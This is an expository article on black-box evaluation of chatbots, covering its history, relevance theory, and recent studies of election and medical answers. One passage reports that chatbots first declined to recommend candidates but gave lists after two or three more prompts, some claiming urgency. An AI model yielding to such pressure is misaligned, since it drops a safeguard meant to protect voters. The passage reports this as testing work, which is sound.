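# Black-box evaluation of chatbots: what scoring replies alone can and cannot show

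## What black-box evaluation is

Black-box evaluation tests a system by looking only at its inputs and outputs. For a chatbot, the input is the user's message along with the conversation so far, and the output is mainly the chatbot's reply. An evaluator collects replies, scores them against some standard and reports the scores. Glass-box evaluation, which many researchers now call white-box, instead examines the program's internal parts or activity. Outsiders who test AI systems today mostly have to use black-box evaluation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies, they typically send queries to a model through an external interface and observe the outputs, without seeing the model's internal components.

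### Where the distinction comes from

Palmer and Finin's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1990) defines black-box evaluation as concerning "what a system does". The evaluator gives the system a set of inputs and checks whether it produces the correct output for each one. The report, which came from a December 1988 meeting on how to measure progress in programs that process human language, contrasts this with glass-box evaluation. Glass-box evaluation concerns "how the system works", including the range of linguistic constructions it can handle, the data structures it builds and the efficiency of its algorithms. Ordinary users can run a black-box test, but many glass-box tests need the person who built the system.

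One of their examples is a line from an equipment trouble report: "Replaced interlock switch with new one." A program that turns such reports into database records has to enter the new part in the right field, which requires working out what "one" refers to. A black-box test checks what the program entered in the field, while a glass-box test checks whether and how the program linked "one" to the switch. Two programs can fill in the field identically by very different means, and the difference may show only when someone tries to adapt them to a new subject.

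Output scores also combine linguistic coverage with robustness, which a developer would like to measure separately. In June 1989 several groups entered their systems in a common black-box test of message understanding. A system that handled 60 percent of the linguistic phenomena robustly could outscore one that handled 80 percent only under ideal conditions. That suited end users, who wanted correct answers however the system reached them, but the scores gave developers little idea of what to fix. The workshop had set aside programs for understanding dialogue as too immature for black-box testing.

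Whether a test is black-box or glass-box depends on which system is being evaluated. Palmer and Finin give the example of a parser, the component that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Comparing its output with the correct structures is a black-box test of the parser. But a parser is useful to users only as part of a larger system, and for that system the same result is glass-box information because it shows how well one component works. Similarly, when a chatbot searches a set of documents before it answers, a black-box test of the search step alone gives glass-box information about the chatbot.

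Later writers used "black box" and "glass box" in different senses. Simpson and Fraser (1993), in *Black box and glass box evaluation of the SUNDIAL system*, sorted the metrics for a spoken dialogue system by whether they treated the system as a whole or looked at its parts. Hirschman and Thompson, in *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, noted that some people meant this contrast, while others meant a vaguer one between describing how a system works and measuring how well it works. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, distinguished the two by whether the system's parameters are visible, as in a glass-box evaluation, or hidden, as in a black-box one. For chatbots, the useful distinction is whether the evaluator needs access to anything besides the conversation.

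### One chatbot measured both ways

*Different measurements metrics to evaluate a chatbot system* (Abu Shawar and Atwell, 2007) applies both kinds of measurement to the same conversations. Abu Shawar and Atwell built their Afrikaans chatbot on ALICE, a program that stores patterns paired with ready-made replies and sends a reply when the user's message fits its pattern. People usually write these patterns by hand, but Abu Shawar and Atwell generated theirs from transcribed Afrikaans speech, using one speaker's turn as the pattern and the next turn as the reply. In their English example, one speaker says "Hello" and the other answers "Hello Donald", so the chatbot would reply "Hello Donald" to any user who typed "hello".

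The first version required an exact match, which was rare. It answered "ja" most of the time, and its testers found it disappointing and frustrating. Abu Shawar and Atwell then added two looser rules. One matched the first word of the message, and the other matched its most significant word, which they took to be the least frequent one. After adding them, they counted how many replies each rule had produced in four dialogues.

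| Rule behind the reply | Dialogue 1 | Dialogue 2 | Dialogue 3 | Dialogue 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| First word | 9 | 15 | 23 | 4 | 51 |
| Most significant word | 13 | 2 | 19 | 9 | 43 |
| No match | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| All turns | 23 | 21 | 51 | 17 | 112 |

Recording which rule selected each reply is a glass-box measurement, because the words of a reply do not reveal the rule. The chatbot selected 94 of the 112 replies by matching a single word, and it found no match on only five turns. Abu Shawar and Atwell concluded that the looser rules help the chatbot find answers and keep the conversation going, though they ran no significance test.

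For the black-box measurement, they asked an Afrikaans-speaking teacher to read the transcripts and mark each reply as reasonable, weird but understandable, or nonsensical. They published the shares as a chart and interpreted it as showing that, for this evaluator, a nonsensical reply was the most likely outcome. The chatbot had found a match on 107 of its 112 turns, but the teacher still judged many of its replies nonsensical.

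A developer needs the rule counts to know that exact matching is rarely used and that one-word matches produce most of the replies. The counts don't show how the replies read, since even an exact match can produce "Hello Donald". The teacher's labels show this, at least for one reader, but not the cause of a bad reply. A nonsensical reply might come from the first-word rule, the significant-word rule or an odd passage in the source conversations. Abu Shawar and Atwell reported the counts and the labels separately, but tabulating the labels against the rules would have shown them which rule to repair.

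Users' informal comments, which are also black-box evidence, were more favorable than the teacher's judgments. Users found the improved version less repetitive and more interesting. The two results are consistent because the users were comparing the chatbot with its predecessor, which mostly said "ja", while the teacher was judging each reply on its own.

### What counts as output today

The Afrikaans chatbot produced only a line of text. Present-day chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and their output comes in several forms. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using the company's Claude models, shows responses divided into blocks. A text block contains the answer itself. A thinking block contains written reasoning that precedes the answer. A tool-use block contains a tool call, which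 is a request for other software to do something, such as fetch the weather in Paris. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator can read all of these blocks but not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers the model computes while producing each reply).

The reasoning a chatbot's developer releases is usually not what the model wrote. Anthropic returns only a summary written by a different model, and for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the interface omits even that by default. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary. An outside evaluator who scores Claude's "reasoning" is therefore scoring another model's summary of it, and even the raw text may not fully show what produced the answer.

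*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "grey-box access", borrowed from security and software testing, for partial access between black-box and fully open, such as seeing the probabilities from which the model samples its words. Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's raw written reasoning as black-box and word probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), written for investigators who arrive after an incident, uses a stricter definition that limits black-box access to inputs, outputs, timing and other observable behavior. It counts records of tool calls, system logs and the operator's standing instructions to the model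 as grey-box.

Much of the disagreement arises because testers see different things. A company that builds a product on someone else's model receives the tool calls as part of each response. A regulator, or a customer typing into the finished product, may see only the final text. Readers therefore learn fairly little from the label "black-box" unless the evaluator lists what was visible.

### The basic choices in an output-only test

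Hirschman and Thompson divide the design of a performance test into a criterion (the abstract quality being tested), a measure (the figure used to represent it) and a method (how that figure is obtained). In the Afrikaans study the criterion was reasonableness, the measure was the share of replies under each label, and the method was one teacher reading transcripts. Chatbot tests differ mostly in their method.

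Some tests use fixed transcripts and others use live conversation. In static evaluation, as Finch and Choi (2020) describe it in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, the evaluator samples excerpts from conversations between people, has the chatbot write the next turn, and shows the result to raters, who score it. In interactive evaluation, the rater talks with the chatbot and scores it afterwards. Static tests take less time and effort, and can use the same excerpts for every system. Of the 20 papers on open-ended chat systems in Finch and Choi's survey, 16 used static evaluation and two used interactive. But because the chatbot writes only the last line of each excerpt in a static test, raters can't see whether it becomes incoherent over several turns. The Afrikaans study combined the two methods by having a third person score transcripts of live conversations.

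The evaluator must also decide how much of a conversation to score at once. Labels on single replies show where a conversation went wrong, but they can miss faults that involve several replies. If a chatbot promises delivery on Tuesday and three turns later promises Thursday, each reply may look good in isolation. Averaging scores over replies can also hide problems. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, cites the researcher Ehud Reiter's point that the worst case may reflect users' experience better than the average does, because one complete breakdown can make a system unusable, even if such breakdowns are rare.

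Raters can give each reply an absolute score on a scale, which raises the problem of turning labels into numbers, or they can compare two systems and pick the better one. Abu Shawar and Atwell used a comparison to evaluate another of their chatbots, which answered questions from a university department's help pages. They had 21 staff and students look for answers with the chatbot and with a Google search of the same pages. Averaged over the questions, 47% of users preferred the chatbot and 11% preferred Google. This result ranks the two systems but doesn't show whether either is good. The trial also measured how many users found an answer. On average, 68% did with the chatbot and 46% did with Google, so about a third of users failed to find an answer even with the preferred system.

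Finally, a person or a machine can do the scoring. The most common automatic metric in Finch and Choi's survey, used in 14 of the 20 papers, measures how many words a reply shares with one that a human wrote at the same point in the conversation. Finch and Choi note that the usual automatic metrics correlate only weakly with human judgment, as one would expect, since many good replies to the same remark have no words in common. A newer option is the judge model, a language model that scores another system's replies. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models and found that 81% relied at least partly on exact agreement with a correct answer, 17% on judge models and 13% on human ratings. Exact agreement suits arithmetic and multiple choice, but it can't score a reply to someone who has just described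 a bad week, so chatbot evaluation relies heavily on human raters and judge models. Language models can also play the user, as Braggaar and colleagues describe, so an evaluator can now run a whole live test with no person in the conversation.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. For example, the Afrikaans teacher's labels would be reliable if the teacher labeled the replies the same way a month later. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on judge models, links reliability to random error, which makes scores vary between runs. A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Systematic error threatens validity, and repetition does not expose it. Anyone who recounted the rules behind the Afrikaans replies would get 107 matches out of 112 every time, but that number would still be a bad measure of whether the chatbot made sense. This is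 why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, calls reliability necessary but insufficient.

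## The case for scoring outputs alone

Evaluators often use black-box tests because they can see only a system's outputs. But people who could look inside a system have also chosen to score its outputs alone. Many of their reasons date from arguments in the late 1980s and early 1990s over how to measure progress in language software.

### Comparing systems that work differently

In the early 1990s ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored a series of machine translation evaluations. John White of PRC, the company that carried them out, discussed them at a 1994 conference panel, whose statements appear in King, Bennett and colleagues' *The Role of MT Evaluation*. White had expected to evaluate a translation program by examining its internal workings. For a program built on grammatical rules, that would mean giving it sentences known to be hard to translate and tracking whether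 the right rules were applied. But ARPA's systems differed so much that no internal check could apply to all of them, so the evaluators compared the translations, which every system produced.

Abu Shawar and Atwell could count how often their Afrikaans chatbot matched a whole message or a single word. A language model doesn't use such matching rules, so that count can't be used to compare the two systems. An evaluator can still send both the same message and compare their replies.

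White came to think that developers should rely more on black-box tests, even for their own systems, because internal checks tend to depend on the developer's theory of language. For example, a developer may ask how a rival program handles "subject raising" (the construction in "Ann seems to like it", where Ann is the subject of "seems" but does the liking) without noticing that the question makes sense only within certain theories of grammar. White also said that tests designed without reference to a system's internals "invariably" turned up weaknesses that nobody had thought to check for. White had worked on such tests but gave no examples for this strong claim.

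Output scores are a better guide to choosing a program for immediate use than to choosing which research to fund. Hobbs, a researcher at SRI International, doubted in *Some Notes on Performance Evaluation for Natural Language Systems* (2004) that comparisons between systems mean much. Hobbs gave the example of two programs that work out what pronouns refer to. One uses simple grammatical rules and gets 90% of the test cases right, while the other draws inferences from the content of the text and gets 40%. The first may have reached its limit and the second could eventually surpass it, so a funder who goes by the score could drop the better line of research. But someone who needs a program this year has good reason to pick the one that scores 90%. The other program's potential is an expert's guess, and Hobbs accepted that such ratings are subjective.

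### Measuring what users meet

An output score reflects what users receive, including failures that have little to do with the quality of the linguistic analysis. In MUCK II, a June 1989 test of message understanding, a robust system with 60% coverage could outscore a fragile one with 80% because, as Palmer and Finin noted, coping with partial input mattered so much.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each message contains three constructions, and a program must handle each one to fill in one field of a database. The fragile program handles 80% of constructions but returns nothing for a message if it fails on any of the three. If its failures are independent, it handles all three in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of messages, and so fills about 51% of the fields. The robust program handles only 60% of constructions, but it skips only the ones it can't handle, so it fills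 60% of the fields. With five constructions per message, the fragile program would drop to about 33% and the robust one would stay at 60%.

A buyer who needs a full database should choose the robust program, as the score suggests. But a builder can't see from the score that the fragile program already has the better grammar and may need only a way to recover when one construction fails. Hobbs made a similar point about systems that are real advances but perform terribly for a trivial reason, such as a small dictionary. Hobbs wanted evaluators to keep two sets of test sentences, one chosen on linguistic grounds to test a system's components and one collected from typical users to test the whole system.

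Scores for components can also make a system look worse than it is. Abu Shawar and Atwell cite an evaluation of ARPA's spoken language systems in which the error rate for understanding sentences was much lower than the error rate for recognizing them. The systems evidently interpreted many sentences correctly even when they recognized some of the words incorrectly, so the recognition error rate alone would have overstated the trouble they caused users.

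Hobbs also warned that developers can often gear a system to explicit test criteria and so disguise its real shortcomings. The plan for MUCK II gave developers 100 training messages from a single subject area and set aside two groups, of 20 and 10 messages, for testing. Separate test messages stop developers from simply storing the answers, but developers can still write rules for the stock phrases of that subject area, which would raise the score and be useless elsewhere. Hobbs's complaint was about explicit criteria in general, so it applies to internal tests too. But an evaluator who can read the rules might spot the narrow ones, while one who sees only outputs has to try the system on new material. With language models, the worry extends to leaked test questions and training that targets the score. Hobbs advised evaluators to report results by category, avoid a composite score and never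 let the criteria guide research.

Two other panelists in King and colleagues thought output quality was too narrow a measure of what users need. Scott Bennett of Logos, a translation software company, noted that a customer may accept output below the developers' own standards if someone can correct it quickly. Mary Flanagan of the online service CompuServe listed questions that evaluators can't answer by scoring the translated text, such as what the system costs, how fast it has to be and who will maintain it.

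An evaluation can get closer to users' needs by scoring task success, meaning whether people did what they set out to do. Abu Shawar and Atwell did this when they compared their help-page chatbot, FAQchat, with Google. Nine staff and twelve postgraduates received 15 set tasks and could add five of their own. Each query returned FAQchat's and Google's answers in separate columns. Users could phrase a question however they liked and try again if the first attempt failed.

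Students found answers more often than staff did, both with FAQchat (73% against 61%) and with Google (49% against 43%). FAQchat's overall success rate was 68%, against Google's 46%, even though the tasks deliberately included some for which FAQchat had no answer. Among all users, 47% preferred FAQchat, 11% preferred Google and 42% chose neither. (The paper gives FAQchat's share as 51% among staff and 41% among students, but these figures are probably swapped, since only the reverse averages to 47% across nine staff and twelve students.) Users who preferred FAQchat liked getting a direct answer, or at least fewer links to look through. Those who preferred Google were used to it and found it easier to steer with keywords.

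Nobody had to judge whether FAQchat's replies were well written, or trace how it had found them. But users reported whether they had found an answer, so anyone who accepted a wrong answer counted as a success. That may not matter much for a help page on printing, since the user will soon discover the mistake, but it matters more when the mistake shows up only after a deadline has passed.

### Doing without a theory of meaning

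Participants in Palmer and Finin's workshop largely agreed on how to check a program's grammatical analysis, but not on how to check its representation of a sentence's meaning. Researchers interested in cognitive structure, in formal logic and in word meaning accused one another of ignoring essential parts of the subject, and nearly everyone used a different notation. Without a shared notation, nobody could write down a correct representation of a sentence to score programs against.

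Scoring a task avoids the disagreement over how a program should represent meaning. In the workshop's example of the replaced interlock switch, two researchers might never agree on how to represent the word "one", but they can still agree that the database should list a new interlock switch among the installed parts. Palmer and Finin concluded that, for the time being, such tasks were the only way to compare how systems handled meaning.

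They also saw the drawback that a program can do well on a task for many reasons besides the quality of its representations. For example, a program that always copied the only part named in a message would get the interlock switch right without working out what "one" referred to. This might be acceptable to a buyer whose messages all name a single part. It becomes a problem when a message mentions two parts, or when someone takes the score as evidence for the much larger claim that the program understands what it reads.

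Open conversation weakens the argument further. A reply to "I've had a terrible week" can't be checked against a correct answer, as a database field or a registration deadline can, so evaluators have to decide what makes such a reply good before they can score it. They need some shared idea of what the user meant and what would count as an answer, even though they no longer need a theory of how the program represents meaning.

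### Testing closed systems from outside

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that outsiders often can't access a commercial chatbot's activations. Outsiders can still ask the chatbot questions, though. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of this kind, covering five chatbots and two AI features of Google's search engine.

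The nonprofit's founder described the method and early results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, kept the exact wording and asked about the candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. By late October they had analyzed 151,872 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

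On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the results were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The researchers could find all this without the companies' cooperation. Anyone can check a disputed answer, because states publish their voting rules.

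McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had done part of its research through an API, the interface developers use to build on a model. Some of Claude's safeguards might therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

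The choice of interface could affect the results. Anthropic explains in an update on its election safeguards that Claude doesn't automatically know about recent developments but can look up current information when web search is enabled. Software that reaches Claude through the API may or may not have search turned on. If the nonprofit's comparison is sound, however, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. Anyone could test this by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. Anthropic's election tests used more than 600 prompts to check whether Claude triggered a web search, but a chatbot can search the web and still report the wrong deadline.

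Outsiders are less able to estimate how often a fault affects real users. NPR also ran a small test in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI responded that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in one week of September, requests about whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Bot Mutiny likewise cautions that it isn't clear how often real voters encounter such answers. The companies hold the usage records needed to find out, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies report.

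An outside score also depends on what the evaluator counts as a fault, and it can go out of date quickly. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.9%, because an incomplete answer may contain no false statement. By the time NPR published its story, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic had updated Claude's default instructions on its website. October's error rates may therefore no longer describe the products people are using.

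### Good replies and poor decisions

Even an accurate reply may not help the person who reads it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Using ten medical scenarios written by doctors, the researchers asked participants to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They assigned participants to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

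When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

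Much of the loss happened during the conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the models' suggestions, so a correct condition could come up in the chat but be missing from the participant's final answer. Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models did well on standard medical knowledge questions, and simulated conversations in which a language model played the patient poorly predicted how real people would do.

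The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people who are actually ill might describe them more fully. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But if a newer model scored higher on its own, that would be weak evidence that the problem had gone away, since the 2024 models already identified relevant conditions in almost every case. Medical training doesn't reliably close the gap either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a trial with 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model performed strongly by itself.

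Bean, Payne and colleagues scored the decision a person made after the conversation instead of the model's reply, but their trial is still a black-box evaluation because they never looked inside the models. Such a trial needs a control group and many participants, so it is far more expensive than having raters read transcripts. The researchers recommend running one before companies offer chatbots to the public for health care. A score on replies to complete, well-written cases shows a health service what a model can do with information that many of the trial's participants did not give it.

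## What makes a reply relevant

A rater who labels a reply "relevant" must mean that it is relevant to something. That could be the subject of the user's message, or what the user doesn't yet know or is trying to decide. The label can change depending on which one the rater chooses.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is ibuprofen safe with my blood pressure tablets?" The user has a headache, knows that ibuprofen is a painkiller and wants to decide whether to take one now. Suppose also that, for this user's tablets, the true answer is no. Here are six possible replies:

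- "Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug."
- "Which tablets do you take?"
- "Yes, that's perfectly safe."
- "Check with a pharmacist before you take it."
- "Penicillin is an antibiotic."
- "I don't know."

### Kinds of relevance in information science

Information scientists needed a definition of relevance because they tested search systems by counting how many of the retrieved documents were relevant. Saracevic (2007), reviewing some 30 years of this work, treats relevance as a relation in which information is relevant to something, by some criterion and to some degree. Saracevic lists five kinds of relevance, which differ in what that "something" is. System relevance concerns how a search program matches documents to a query, and the other four apply directly to a chatbot's replies.

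A reply is topically relevant if it is about the same subject as the query, a criterion called "aboutness". The definition and the false yes both pass because they are about ibuprofen. The penicillin reply fails unless the rater takes the subject to be medicines in general.

Cognitive relevance, or pertinence, is the relation between the information and the user's state of knowledge. Its criteria include informativeness, novelty and information quality. The reply that gives a definition does badly here because the name of a drug class means nothing to this user. The false "yes" tells the user something new, but the quality of the information is poor.

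Situational relevance, or utility, relates the information to the user's task or problem. Saracevic's criteria for it include whether the information helps the user make a decision and whether it reduces uncertainty. Information that does one usually does the other, but the false yes removes the user's uncertainty and leads to the wrong decision.

Affective relevance is how the information relates to the user's goals, emotions and motivations. Its criteria include satisfaction and success. A user who hopes to hear "yes" will be satisfied with the false yes, at least for a while. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of how to score chatbots that carry out tasks, shows that satisfaction and success can differ widely. A panel of three people rated user satisfaction in customer-service conversations, and an automatic check recorded whether the chatbot had completed the task. The panel rated the user as satisfied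 in 40 conversations, but the chatbot had failed in 23 of them.

Researchers disagree about whether the other kinds of relevance depend on topical relevance. Saracevic describes a nested scheme by Soergel, in which information is topically relevant if it can help answer the user's question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and useful if it also tells the user something new. Under this scheme, off-topic information cannot be useful. Harter rejected topical relevance in favor of changes in the reader's state of mind. The ibuprofen example gives Harter's view some support. A chatbot that named a different painkiller that was safe with the tablets would leave the question about ibuprofen unanswered, but the user could treat the headache.

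### Relevance in conversation

Philosophers and linguists started from conversation between people rather than document searches. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in a conversation normally expect each other to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that stage. He called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims. Under the maxims of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as required and no more, and under those of Quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. The maxims of Manner cover clarity and brevity, and the only maxim of Relation is "Be relevant."

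Grice illustrated the maxim "be relevant" with someone mixing ingredients for a cake, who doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be welcome later. So a contribution has to suit the immediate need, not just the general activity. By this standard the definition of ibuprofen isn't relevant, because it fits the topic but not the immediate need. But Grice admitted that the short maxim hides difficult problems, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift as people legitimately change the subject. An evaluator who copies "be relevant" into a rubric (the raters' written instructions) takes on the same problems.

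Grice covered truth under separate maxims, so the false yes can satisfy Relation even though it is untrue. "I don't know" can satisfy Relation as well. In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the asker needs, but the speaker lacks the evidence for a more precise one. An honest "I don't know" is the extreme case, in which the speaker lacks the evidence for any answer.

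*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines information as relevant to a particular person at a particular time if, combined with what the person already assumes, it makes a worthwhile difference to how they represent the world. In such a difference, called a positive cognitive effect, the person may reach a new true conclusion, or strengthen, revise or abandon an existing belief. Other things being equal, information is more relevant when these effects are larger and take less effort to get.

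In their example, Mary, who is allergic to chicken, phones her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent sentence that includes some arithmetic, because the arithmetic would make Mary work harder to reach the same conclusions. "No, not with those tablets" would be more relevant to the ibuprofen user than any of the six replies. A ten-page leaflet containing that sentence would be less relevant than the sentence alone.

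Wilson and Sperber don't count false conclusions as positive effects. On their account, the false yes is irrelevant if its only effect is to make the user believe something untrue, even if it seems relevant. A rater who adopts this account therefore can't score relevance without also checking the facts.

Wilson and Sperber's relevance theory is hard to turn into a score. They describe relevance as comparative and doubt that every aspect of cognitive effect and processing effort can be measured. Saracevic objected in 2007 that they had supported the theory with invented dialogues and that nobody had tested it experimentally. The theory can still help an evaluator see why two raters might disagree.

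The table applies each notion to the six replies and, for comparison, shows whether each reply is true. The entries concern one invented user, and a reader could dispute several of them.

| Notion | Definition | Which tablets? | False yes | Ask a pharmacist | Penicillin | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Cognitive | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
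| Situational | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Affective | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Grice's maxim of Relation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wilson and Sperber | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| True | Yes | Not applicable | No | Not applicable | Yes | Yes, if honest |

Only the penicillin reply fails every test of relevance. The question about the tablets does fairly well on all of them, because it moves toward an answer and lets the user infer that the answer depends on the tablets. The topical relevance of "I don't know" is hard to judge because the words have no subject apart from the question. The reply adds nothing to the user's knowledge of the drugs, but it has a small positive effect because it tells the user to look elsewhere.

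### Qualities that raters may confuse with relevance

The table's last row shows the difference between relevance and correctness. "Penicillin is an antibiotic" is true but irrelevant, while the false "yes" addresses what the user asked. If an evaluator has only one label for both qualities, a low score could mean that the chatbot misunderstood the question or that it understood and got the answer wrong, and a developer would fix these problems in different ways.

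Helpfulness, meaning whether the reply leaves the user better off, is closest to situational relevance, but it also depends on what happens next. "Which tablets do you take?" is a relevant question, but it doesn't help the user if the chatbot can't use the answer. Helpfulness may also include a kind tone or a clear layout, which an irrelevant reply can also have.

A specific reply is one that would suit few questions. "Check with a pharmacist" could answer almost any question about medicines, so it is relevant but not specific. A detailed description of how ibuprofen tablets are coated is specific, but it wouldn't help someone asking how to treat a headache. Evaluators who want to discourage vague replies should score specificity separately from relevance, because otherwise raters may reward irrelevant detail.

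Coherence concerns how a reply fits together and how it fits with the earlier conversation. If the user names the tablets and the chatbot asks again, "Which tablets do you take?", the repeated question is about the right subject but incoherent, because the user has just answered it. A reply can also be coherent without being relevant. For example, a chatbot could follow the definition with three well-ordered paragraphs on the history of painkillers and never mention the blood pressure tablets.

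Finally, a source supports a reply if it contains the same claim. A supported reply can still be false or irrelevant. The false yes might accurately cite a web page where the combination is wrongly described as safe. A correct quotation from a leaflet about penicillin would also be supported, but it would be irrelevant to the question.

### Replies that depend on an unstated inference

One person asks, "Are you coming tonight?" and the other replies, "I have an exam tomorrow." Most listeners would understand this as a no, even though the reply is literally only about an exam. They assume that the speaker meant to answer the question, and they know that people often study or sleep early before an exam.

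Wilson and Sperber call this kind of conclusion a contextual implication. It follows from the reply and the context together, but from neither alone. If "tonight" refers to a study group for the same exam, the same five words probably mean yes. So a rater may need to know what the event is to tell whether the reply means yes or no, as well as to judge how good it is.

Grice called what a speaker suggests without stating it an implicature. In one well-known example, a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver can infer that it is, or at least may be, open. Grice says a hearer works this out from the conventional meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle, the context and background knowledge, and assumes that both sides share all of these.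 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for example by adding "but I don't know whether it is open."

Sometimes the hearer has to supply a missing fact. In Wilson and Sperber's *Outline of Relevance Theory*, Peter asks whether George is a good sailor, and Mary replies that all the English are good sailors. Peter can treat this as an answer only by assuming that George is English, which he may not have known.

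An evaluator who scores relevance by shared words or shared subject would fail all of these replies. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake, because hearers assume that a speaker has a point and look for it. The Afrikaans chatbot described earlier often chose a reply by matching a single word, but a generous user or rater might read a sensible answer into such a reply. That inference may be good enough for a black-box evaluation of what the user received, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot worked out the connection.

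### The argument from the asker's purpose

If relevance depends on context, a rater who lacks the context has a problem. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Whether a reply is relevant depends on the asker's purpose and knowledge.
2. An outside rater sees only the transcript.
3. The transcript doesn't settle what the asker's purpose and knowledge are.
4. So the rater scores the reply against a guess about the asker.

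Whether the definition of ibuprofen is a relevant reply depends on the asker's purpose and knowledge. It is useless to the user with the headache. But a nurse might remember a warning against combining nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with these tablets, and have forgotten only which class ibuprofen belongs to. The definition would answer the nurse's question, even though the two transcripts could be identical.

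Relevance can also change for the same person. In a companion review of experiments, Saracevic (2007) describes a study by Smithson in which 22 graduate students judged documents at the start and end of a semester-long assignment. Of the documents they judged relevant at the start, they still judged 82% relevant at the end. The text of the other 18% had not changed, so the difference came from the students, their task or the consistency of their judgments.

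Still, relevance depends only partly on the asker. By definition, topical relevance doesn't depend on why someone asks. Saracevic found that topic was usually the most important criterion for real users, although they also considered accuracy, novelty, clarity and how well the information suited their task. Hardly any asker would want the penicillin reply. The argument is therefore strongest for replies that are on topic but might not be useful, which probably include most of a modern chatbot's replies.

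In many tests, raters see only the transcript, but an evaluator can also give them a profile of the user or a description of the task. The transcript itself may also reveal the user's purpose, as it would if the user had written, "I have a headache and there's only ibuprofen in the house". A single question with no history leaves raters much more to guess.

For many test questions, the relevance of a reply depends on the asker's purpose. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models and had a model classify them, allowing more than one label per query. The model labeled 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information. It labeled only 27% as closed questions with a specific answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", for which the asker's purpose hardly matters.

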